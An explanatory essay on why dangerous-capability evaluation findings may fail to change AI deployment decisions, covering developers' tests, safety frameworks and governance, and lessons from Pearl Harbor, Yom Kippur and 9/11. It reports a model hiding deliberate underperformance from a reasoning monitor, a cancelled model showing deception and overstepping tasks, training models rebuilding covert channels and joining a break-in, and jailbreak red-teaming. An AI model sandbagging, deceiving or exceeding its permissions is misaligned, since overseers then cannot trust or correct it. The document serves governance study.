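# Why dangerous capability evaluation findings may fail to change AI deployment decisions

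## What is a dangerous capability finding, and what can a developer do with one?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause severe harm or help someone cause it, for example by breaking into protected computers or guiding work on a pathogen. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tests before release and often during training. A finding is the result of a test together with the testers' interpretation of it. It informs the deployment decision, which is the choice to release, restrict, delay or cancel a model, or to use it inside the company. A worrying finding changes that decision only if someone reads it, believes it and gives something up because of it.

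According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, a capability, however impressive, is dangerous only when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible route to harm. The guide compares that route to a ladder. A would-be attacker already has some rungs, such as money, training or equipment, and AI adds others. The rungs still missing matter as much as the ones the model supplies. A model that explains uranium enrichment does not provide centrifuges, so the same explanation may be of little use to a novice but of considerable use to a state laboratory.

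### How developers test

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, groups developers' methods into three broad types. A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one the developer already judged safe enough to release. A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific skill that experts think stands between an attacker and serious harm. In a threat simulation, people attempt the core steps of a mock attack, some with the model and some without, and testers compare the two groups' success rates.

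OpenAI's virology test is a bottleneck assessment. The company hypothesizes that novices who want to make a known pathogen mostly lack hands-on laboratory skill, so it asks models to troubleshoot experiments. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the model's results on 322 questions from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Each question describes a laboratory scenario and lists four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Astra scored 55.8%, while 36 expert virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's warning threshold was 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

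CSIS cites evidence on both written protocols and laboratory work. In one study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a multi-step task.

Cybersecurity tests can come much closer to the actual harm. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and told it to find unknown flaws and exploit them. Human experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts later determined that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the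 attack to the official release. It also succeeded against a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours.

The helper agents are part of elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do. Weak elicitation produces a low score that can be mistaken for evidence of safety. OpenAI therefore treats its evaluation results as a lower bound on a model's capabilities.

In red-teaming, skilled people or other models try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system before others do. In biology, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts meant to trick a model into giving dangerous help. Astra refused 98.2% of the prompts in the severe category, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 10.3%. The attackers had targeted earlier models, which widens the gap. In cybersecurity, four private organisations attacked Astra's protections through an interface that showed them which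 layer had blocked an attempt. They looked for jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's refusals, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that yielded help with writing exploits, and the company added protections against them.

### Ability, tendency and safeguards

The virology and browser tests measure what a model can do, while the red-teaming exercises measure how well its safeguards hold up. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as trained refusals, monitoring, restricted access, or security around the model's files. Developers separately study how a model tends to behave when nobody is attacking it, under the name of alignment. A model may obediently help a criminal, or break rules while trying to be useful.

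*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) shows why a single measurement misleads. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each answered 70–75% of a set of questions on hazardous chemistry correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as requests that an attacker might make, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it had answered only 45% of the original questions correctly. The compliance results alone don't distinguish o1's safety from Gemini's. o1's safety depended on its refusals, which someone who stole the model's files might train away, whereas Gemini had less dangerous knowledge to give. The models are now old, and the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, but the reasoning also applies to newer models.

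The three measurements also interfere with one another. A capability test is worthless if the model deliberately underperforms, so OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that Astra can hide deliberate underperformance when instructed to, but not that it tends to do so unprompted.

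### Thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, that should trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. Developers publish their thresholds in a safety framework, a policy that links the thresholds to safeguards and decisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares the policies of the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Nine of the companies named capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

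OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development as well. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

These thresholds are written in words, so someone has to judge whether a set of test scores meets them. OpenAI counted Astra above its warning line on three of four novice-level biology tests. On the fourth, the model scored 41% against a line of 54%. The company also suspected that two of the tests had become too easy to be very informative. As a precaution, it treated the model as High. Someone else could have weighed the same four scores differently.

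### The range of responses

The mildest response is to publish the finding and release the model unchanged. This can be appropriate, because a finding may correctly show low risk. OpenAI ran four tests for Critical biological ability on Astra, and every result fell below the threshold. One test asked the model to predict how readily bat coronaviruses would enter cells through 35 mammalian versions of a receptor. Its best score was 0.45, and the threshold was 0.75. OpenAI kept its biological safeguards at the High level, which was reasonable on that evidence, although the company calls these thresholds preliminary. Whether a worse result would have led to a different decision is a better sign of a finding's influence than whether the release changed.

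A developer can instead add safeguards, as OpenAI did for Astra, which met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, lists the added safeguards, including a monitor that watches for unauthorised behaviour whenever outside customers run the model with tools.

Restricting access means giving a capability to some people and withholding it from others. Two days before Astra launched, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported such a restriction. Anthropic had already limited Claude Mythos to select companies because the model could exploit the flaws it found (MacRumors, 2026). These limits can have a large effect. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under standard settings and 92% under the settings OpenAI reserves for approved defenders, who use such exploits to check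 whether a flaw is real.

A developer can delay a release to run further tests or improve its protections. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The case for waiting is stronger for such a model because the company cannot withdraw it once people have copies.

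Cancellation is rarer. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The problem was the model's tendencies, which Ray (2026) described in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* as high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back.

The strongest response is to stop training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next model by at least six weeks is a weaker example of a response to a finding. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model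 over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed the delay to a higher general standard of safety and not to any specific incident or concern.

This order only roughly reflects how much a developer gives up. For example, a developer may lose less by briefly pausing training than by cancelling a product. Companies also combine responses. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra and would slow the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It then strengthened its safeguards, limited the cyber features, and released the model on 3 September.

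### Five steps at which a finding can be lost

A finding has to pass through five steps before it can change a decision. The steps are a way to organize what follows, and no company works through them so neatly.

1. Someone must produce the finding. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had limited time with Astra and did not complete its tests of how easily the model could evade monitoring during longer tasks.
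2. Someone must interpret it. On a 60-question biology test Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's line of 80%, but the score rises to 90% if refusals count as correct answers.
3. Someone must pass it upward. Summaries shed caveats: OpenAI included the institute's unfinished tests in its system card and left them out of its seven-point launch overview.
4. The decision-maker must believe it. An executive who remembers the laboratory trial with no significant effect might discount the next alarming biology score.
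5. The decision-maker must act on it. By one timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI caught models in training exploiting shared systems, patched the holes and resumed; within days the models rebuilt their channel, and they later used it in a break-in at another AI company, Hugging Face.

The example of belief is hypothetical. The example of a lost caveat comes from documents written for the public, so it shows only how condensing a report can remove a warning. The steps also overlap. For instance, whether a refusal counts as a correct answer is partly a question of test design. A decision-maker may also believe a finding but go ahead with the release after judging that the benefits outweigh it.

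### Why compare AI companies with intelligence services?

Government intelligence services have had to turn assessments into decisions for much longer than AI companies have. Their specialists assess uncertain evidence, generalists decide what to do about it, and false alarms do harm. The analyst corresponds to the evaluator in an AI company, and the policymaker to the executive. An intelligence failure is a harmful surprise or error that comes from faulty collection or analysis, or from decision-makers' failure to use a sound warning. The warning-response gap is the distance between receiving a credible warning and acting on it. The comparison is less exact for commercial incentives and control. A company profits from release, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when they diverged over whether to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in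 AI safety standoff* (2026). Unlike an analyst counting a rival state's missiles, a company also builds what it assesses, so a bad finding reflects on colleagues' work. The company can also change what it has assessed, by retraining the model or adding safeguards. Amodei (2026) emphasizes this control in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including whether they are willing or required to hold a model back. An executive therefore has more ways to respond to a warning than most policymakers do, and a stronger commercial reason to doubt it. After the GPT-6.1 Astra cancellation, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's decision but argued, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

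## By what route does a finding reach the person who decides?

The voluntary process that worried Barez is partly public, because developers describe it in their safety frameworks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a finding passes from automated tests to an internal advisory group and then to the chief executive, who appoints the group and makes the final decision. A board committee oversees the outcome.

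That text is version 2, dated 15 April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the document because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far. It announced the rewrite eleven days after concluding that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it still classified the model under the Preparedness Framework.

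### From test scores to a recommendation at OpenAI

Before testing starts, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The group also decides whether the framework applies in unclear cases. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, some agents that it uses only internally, and some changes to existing models, such as letting customers fine-tune them.

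Each covered model then goes through automated tests. OpenAI sets an indicative threshold for each test in advance, and a score above it suggests that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The company aims to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings.

The scores go into a Capabilities Report, together with any observations that should affect how the advisory group interprets them. OpenAI does not name the report's author, who has some influence over the decision because they choose which observations to include.

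How OpenAI organises the staff who do this work is disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work by subject. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for biology and cybersecurity. Constantin's original article concluded that no single team has the whole picture. Jain may have it, but whoever makes the decision would then rely more on one person's summary.

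After reading the Capabilities Report, the advisory group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, or conclude that it has not and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming, a laboratory trial or an outside evaluation. OpenAI wants the group to weigh "the totality of available evidence", including how reliable the tests are. However, OpenAI describes the no-further-action outcome only for models that scored below the indicative thresholds. If a model scores above one and the group distrusts the test, OpenAI says only that the group can order more study.

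A model that crosses a threshold needs a second document, the Safeguards Report. This lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each one to safeguards, presents evidence of how well they work, and estimates the residual risk. The advisory group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different release conditions. Recommending that the company cancel the model is not one of the listed options, although a finding of insufficient safeguards should hold up the release until the company fixes them.

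OpenAI also instructs the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk of severe harm. This could simply mean that if one feature creates the danger, the group should recommend restricting that feature and leaving the rest of the launch alone. But under this instruction, the advisers also consider disruption before the chief executive does. Suppose they privately favour a two-month delay but recommend an extra filter because it is less disruptive. The chief executive then sees only the filter and cannot weigh the delay against the disruption it would cause. It would be cleaner for the advisers to state what safety requires and leave the commercial trade-off to the chief executive, who is accountable for it.

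### Who can overrule whom

The framework's Appendix B gives all final decisions to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a person they designate. Leadership decides whether to accept the residual risk and whether to release. It can also act without the advisory group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The chair makes any final decisions for the group, and nothing in Appendix B requires the chair to pass a minority view to Leadership.

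OpenAI's leadership can proceed without the advisory group's advice even when there is no emergency, so it could use this power to release a model. There is a reasonable argument for giving leadership some of this power. An advisory group that could stall indefinitely would hold a veto without being responsible for the company. In an emergency, leadership may also need to act before the group can meet, and OpenAI has a fast-track procedure for urgent risks.

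The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But OpenAI does not require leadership to tell the committee when it rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice. The committee would have to ask, or notice the disagreement in other material. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information, so an employee might discover that leadership had rejected it. The public is less likely to find out, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments but not the group's recommendation.

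Staff can also approach the overseers directly. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is addressed to the board committee and the advisory group by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who wrote it after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff. They argued that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of an employment dispute, but if they are right, the committee is less likely to hear informally about a rejected recommendation. That matters more when no formal rule requires anyone to report it.

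OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, requires the company to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. The document also sets a lower bar for serious harm than the Preparedness Framework does, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. For the European Union, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks. The document refers readers back to Appendix B for details of deployment governance, so the chief executive still decides.

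### Who has to prove what?

The burden of proof at OpenAI depends on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Below the High threshold, the framework generally does not require anyone to show that safeguards work before release. Above it, the company must first show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had, which puts the burden on the people who think the model is safe. But the company presents this as an example of its caution and does not commit to doing it every time.

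A single classification can determine whether a developer has to show that extra safeguards work, as a dispute over OpenAI's model GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI argued that extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. It concluded that the model lacked this autonomy, citing indirect tests and the judgement of experts including the Safety Advisory Group. Under OpenAI's reading, nobody then had to show that the extra safeguards worked. A watchdog claimed that OpenAI had violated California's AI safety law. In the Preparedness Framework, the disputed phrase appears in the description of the risk, but the adjacent list of safeguards calls for protection against misaligned models in large-scale internal use and does not mention autonomy.

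OpenAI has since shifted the burden of proof for some decisions during training. Under the monitoring system it described in August 2026, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The alert can therefore lead to a pause without first going through a report, an advisory group and the chief executive. Such a rule would be harder to apply to a release, because postponing a product usually costs much more than pausing a training run for a few hours.

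OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Researchers would need a positive argument for continuing, even if no test had found cause for alarm. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

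### Anthropic's route

Anthropic's equivalent document is the Responsible Scaling Policy. The latest version listed by Anthropic (2026) is 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026 and follows a complete rewrite in February. The rewrite introduced Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all of the company's deployed models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set detailed safety goals. A report on all models can reveal risks that separate launch reviews would miss, but it may appear too early or too late to inform a particular release. Version 3.3 partly addresses this timing problem by refining how Anthropic issues updates on individual models outside the regular cycle.

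Before the rewrite, under version 2.2 of the policy, one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approved relevant training and deployment decisions and oversaw the policy's implementation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined that version in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and could not tell whether the officer was one of the decision-makers or an independent check on them. An officer who shares responsibility for a launch may find it harder to object than one whose only job is to challenge it. Version 2.2 also committed Anthropic to sharing summaries of its evaluations with the board, staff, government bodies, the public and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors.

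Version 3.2 gave the Trust further powers in April 2026. The Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report, and it approves Anthropic's choice of external reviewers. Anthropic must also brief it regularly. The Trust, which is outside management, can therefore get a second opinion on how the company interprets the evidence. These powers would help it discover that executives had dismissed a warning, but none of them allows it to block a release.

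Employees also have their own reporting channel. In early 2026 Anthropic expanded the ways to report violations of the policy and let staff inquire informally about possible ones. Such a channel is most useful when someone breaks a rule, but an executive who considers a warning and rejects it may not have broken one. OpenAI's procedure for raising concerns has the same limitation.

Anthropic partly avoided relying on a difficult classification by promising risk reports in advance. In February 2026, before the rewrite, its policy required an "affirmative case" for any model that crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company would have to identify the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had mitigated them. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult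 and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, because it had earlier promised one for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That promise required the company to explain the risk whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic later clarified, in version 3.1 of the policy, that it remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require it.

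### Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels and uses safety cases to argue that risks are under control. Google DeepMind aims to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches one of these levels and poses a material risk to public safety, but it does not commit to publishing its evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues rated the framework best of the twelve they examined for explaining how its safeguards relate to its thresholds, though it scored only 50%. They found much less on how decisions are made and challenged, and gave it 10% or less on escalation procedures. An outside reader would therefore struggle to tell who is informed when an executive rejects a safety recommendation.

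Amazon gives clear criteria for release and explains who applies them. It also has a structured process for judging whether its security measures are sufficient, but it says little about a dedicated risk committee.

Meta assigns a role to a specific leadership team and commits to stopping development if safeguards fail. The commitment applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Someone who wants to stop a model's development must therefore show that the model is dangerous and that attackers could not carry out the threat scenario without it.

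xAI's framework commits it to very little. The company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable". A draft contained specific capability thresholds, but xAI removed them from the final version in August 2025.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling and her colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. In a December 2025 study, later revised, they scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. They considered only the frameworks themselves and gave less credit for "we may" than for "we will". Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

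The table shows the overall and governance scores for the six developers discussed here, along with two of the governance criteria.

| Developer | Overall | Governance | Rules for release decisions | Executive risk officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 49% | 75% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 75% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 75% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | at least 50% | 0% |
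| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 75% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% | 0% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | at least 50% | 0% |

Most companies explain how they make a release decision much better than they explain who can challenge it. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% on rules for release, but seven scored zero on internal audit, and seven scored 10% or less on functions that can push back against management. These gaps seem avoidable, since a company that combined the best governance practices already found among the twelve would score 75%.

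Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies keep discretion over major actions, including pausing development, by using phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Companies also often leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto. OpenAI is a partial exception because Appendix B is quite clear about who decides, though this doesn't make the advisory group any more independent.

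The scores have important limits. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, and they measured whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good. A company may have strong internal practices that it doesn't publish, or may break its published promises. SaferAI also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came second on governance with 38%. The study is therefore better evidence of what outsiders can hold developers to than of how executives decide on a release.

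### The case for discretion

Developers have good reasons not to base the decision on a test score alone. OpenAI notes that its automated tests measure only proxies for dangerous capabilities. Some can help show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it. A developer that followed scores mechanically could therefore withhold a safe model because of a poor test, or release a dangerous one because weak elicitation understated its capabilities. Developers can also use their discretion to be more cautious, as OpenAI did when it applied High biological safeguards to Astra despite mixed evidence.

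Anthropic's first policy shows that precise rules can work badly in practice. It required evaluations every three months. In a review published in October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round three days late and said the extra time had allowed better elicitation. The policy also called for a safety buffer that assumed a sixfold increase in scaling, but the company's methods could not confidently predict capabilities that far ahead. Anthropic extended the interval to six months and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance.

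The same review shows the weakness of discretion. Some of Anthropic's evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, which is more serious than a three-day delay because it can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. It may have been right, and it deserves credit for disclosing them, but it was judging the seriousness of its own lapses.

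Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain, but worry that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker commitment unless the reasons are published. Developers also have a legal reason to prefer vague language, even where the evidence would support a clear rule. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, so a specific promise now carries a legal risk that a vague one may avoid.

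Requiring executives to explain themselves would preserve most of the flexibility developers want. A chief executive could still reject the advisers' recommendation, but would have to send a written explanation to people who could reverse the decision. OpenAI already requires a written justification for accepting risk, and its board can overrule management, but the company has not published a rule that the board must receive the justification before a release.

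## What do intelligence failures show about warnings that were given but not acted on?

A written explanation proves that an executive received a warning, but the executive may still have doubted it or decided that the drawbacks of acting on it were too great. Governments have had the same problem for decades. Investigators of surprise attacks almost always find that somebody had evidence beforehand, a pattern that the political scientist James Wirtz named the "first law of intelligence failure". Erik Dahl, a retired US naval intelligence officer, cites this law in the Belfer Center policy brief *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008), then disputes the standard explanations for such failures.

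A warning that was not acted on may have been too vague to act on. The people in charge may also have disbelieved it, or believed it but been unwilling to accept the downsides of any available response. An AI company would need a different remedy for each problem. More precise tests would help with vague findings, but would do little to sway an executive who distrusts the testers or is unwilling to miss a launch date.

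### Pearl Harbor: a missed signal or a missing one?

On 7 December 1941 Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii and killed about 2,400 Americans. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, an air attack on the harbour had been a standard scenario in the fleet's annual exercises since 1928. In August 1941 a Honolulu newspaper ran a headline about the danger of an air raid, attributing the concern to General Walter Short, the army commander in Hawaii.

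Before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, officials in Washington knew that war was close. American codebreakers could read Japan's most secret diplomatic messages, and on 27 November the navy sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning". It listed the Philippines, the Thai or Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo as likely targets, but not Hawaii. General Walter Short, who commanded the army in Hawaii, received a similar message from the army and prepared for sabotage. His crews parked their aircraft close together so that sentries could guard them, which made the planes easier to bomb. Washington had decoded a request from Tokyo for the exact positions of ships in Pearl Harbor, but nobody forwarded it to Short or to Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet. On the morning of the attack, army radar operators in Hawaii detected the approaching planes. The officer they telephoned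 assumed that these were American bombers due from California.

*Pearl Harbor*, by the historian Roberta Wohlstetter (1962), gives the classic explanation. It distinguishes signals, the evidence that pointed towards the attack, from noise, the much larger mass of evidence that pointed elsewhere or nowhere. Tokyo's request about the ships looks damning today, but Japan was collecting information on ships in other ports too. It was easy to tell which messages had mattered only after the attack. On this account, a warning can fail even if nobody is stupid or negligent.

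Wohlstetter did not think better sorting would solve everything. She later wrote that the problem of warning is inseparable from the problem of decision. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) presents this remark alongside Schelling's foreword to her book. Schelling's list of what goes into a surprise includes dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling, internal disagreements that prolong a decision, and people who cannot act until they are sure the moment has come, by which time it is usually too late.

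Dahl (2013), in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, disputes that the necessary warning was there to find. Before Pearl Harbor, Americans had plenty of general evidence that Japan might go to war (strategic warning), but much less precise evidence of where, when and how (tactical warning). A minority of the warnings did concern possible hostile action around Hawaii, according to E-International Relations, which cites Dahl's book. But Parker's research on Japanese naval messages, in *United States Cryptologic History*, supports Dahl. The messages revealed the creation of a massive carrier strike force, but Americans did not translate them until 1945, and no analyst could have picked them out of the noise before then.

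Dahl compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway, six months later. By then Joseph Rochefort's team of navy codebreakers in Hawaii could read parts of a key Japanese naval code. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* recounts that they concluded Japan was planning a major attack on the American base at Midway. Admiral Chester Nimitz, the fleet's new commander, believed them and sent his carriers to ambush the Japanese. Reinhold, in a review of *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, considers this the most convincing evidence for Dahl's thesis that prevention takes both a precise warning and a receptive decision-maker. However, the Americans had better intelligence than in December, and commanders who remembered Pearl Harbor also had good reason to listen. Because both conditions had improved, the comparison cannot show how much either change would have achieved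 alone.

### The Yom Kippur War: a belief that survived the evidence

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, whose military intelligence service had watched both armies mass near the front lines. The service assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis called this belief "the conception". It came from a credible source, secret material from Egypt. But the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, had since decided to fight a limited war without waiting for all of these weapons, and Israel's analysts kept applying the old conditions.

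Events in the spring had strengthened their confidence. In May 1973, after reports that Egypt might soon attack, the Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, ordered costly preparations that included calling up some reserves. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had considered war unlikely, and when no attack came, he appeared to have been right. The expense made it harder to justify another mobilisation in the autumn.

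Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer at Israel's Southern Command, wrote memoranda on 1 and 3 October arguing that Egypt's supposed military exercise was cover for an attack. His superior did not pass them on to intelligence headquarters.

Late on 5 October a highly placed Egyptian source told the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would begin the next day. By morning Israel's leaders believed it. Elazar asked for a full mobilisation and a pre-emptive air strike. Prime Minister Golda Meir approved a large mobilisation but refused the strike because she feared losing American support if Israel fired first. The attack began at about two in the afternoon, before most of the reserves could reach the front.

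The Agranat Commission, the state inquiry that followed, blamed military intelligence for its stubborn attachment to the conception and for promising that it could give enough notice to mobilise. The commission recommended dismissing Elazar, Zeira and several other officers, but did not hold Meir or her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, responsible. Military intelligence later set up a devil's advocate unit to challenge its own assessments.

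The commission's conclusions fit poorly with an influential argument by the American political scientist Richard Betts. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) argued that major failures of attack warning come mainly from leaders' psychology and much less from analysts failing to detect the relevant data. In a passage quoted in Kitchens's *Crisis and Intelligence*, Betts wrote that decision-makers make the most crucial mistakes most often, professional analysts make them occasionally, and collectors of raw information seldom make them. His 1982 book, *Surprise Attack*, included three Arab-Israeli conflicts among its examples of leaders who disbelieved warnings. Yet in 1973 the most influential person to disbelieve the warnings was the chief of military intelligence. Meir and Dayan were relying on his mistaken assessment, and Meir ordered a mobilisation within hours of receiving a better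 warning.

Betts's argument still holds if it applies to anyone with authority over a warning, including a senior analyst. He did not sharply separate analysts from decision-makers, and described analysis and decision as interacting throughout. For an AI company, a receptive chief executive is therefore not enough. A head of safety who has correctly judged several models harmless may be just as attached to a comfortable assumption, and a chief executive who defers to that expert will adopt the same assumption.

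Betts also doubted that reorganisation could prevent such failures, because many sources of error can't be fixed without making another problem worse. A government could mobilise at every sign of danger, but the May preparations cost money and led to later scepticism. It could bring analysts together to share information, but then fewer of them would work independently. In 2005, for example, the commission that examined the mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons recommended more centres to combine analysis from different agencies. According to the CIA's review of *Enemies of Intelligence*, a later book by Betts, he warned that these centres would reduce competition between analysts, create new barriers to sharing information, and become entrenched bureaucracies.

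Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, uses Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War to argue that policymakers get a false sense of security from expecting a warning that nobody could doubt. Waiting for such a warning is therefore a risky way to avoid false alarms. Israel eventually received a warning specific enough to convince almost everyone, but it came less than half a day before the Yom Kippur attack.

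### The summer of 2001: what the president read and what the FBI knew

In the summer of 2001, US intelligence agencies received many reports that al-Qaeda was preparing a major attack. Most pointed to targets overseas. On 6 August, President George W. Bush read a daily intelligence brief headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". Much of it summarised older reports, but it also mentioned suspicious activity in the United States consistent with preparations for hijackings. It gave no date, target or names of likely attackers. According to *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), Bush described the brief as historical in nature. The commission found no indication that he and his top advisers discussed a possible al-Qaeda attack inside the country again before 11 September.

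Lower-ranking officials had more specific information. In July an FBI agent in Phoenix warned headquarters that al-Qaeda might be sending people to American flight schools. In August agents in Minnesota detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whose behaviour had alarmed his instructors. The CIA had known for months that an al-Qaeda operative had travelled to the United States and that another held an American visa, but their names went onto a watchlist only in late August. Both men took part in the hijackings. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, heard about Moussaoui's arrest but saw no connection with al-Qaeda at the time.

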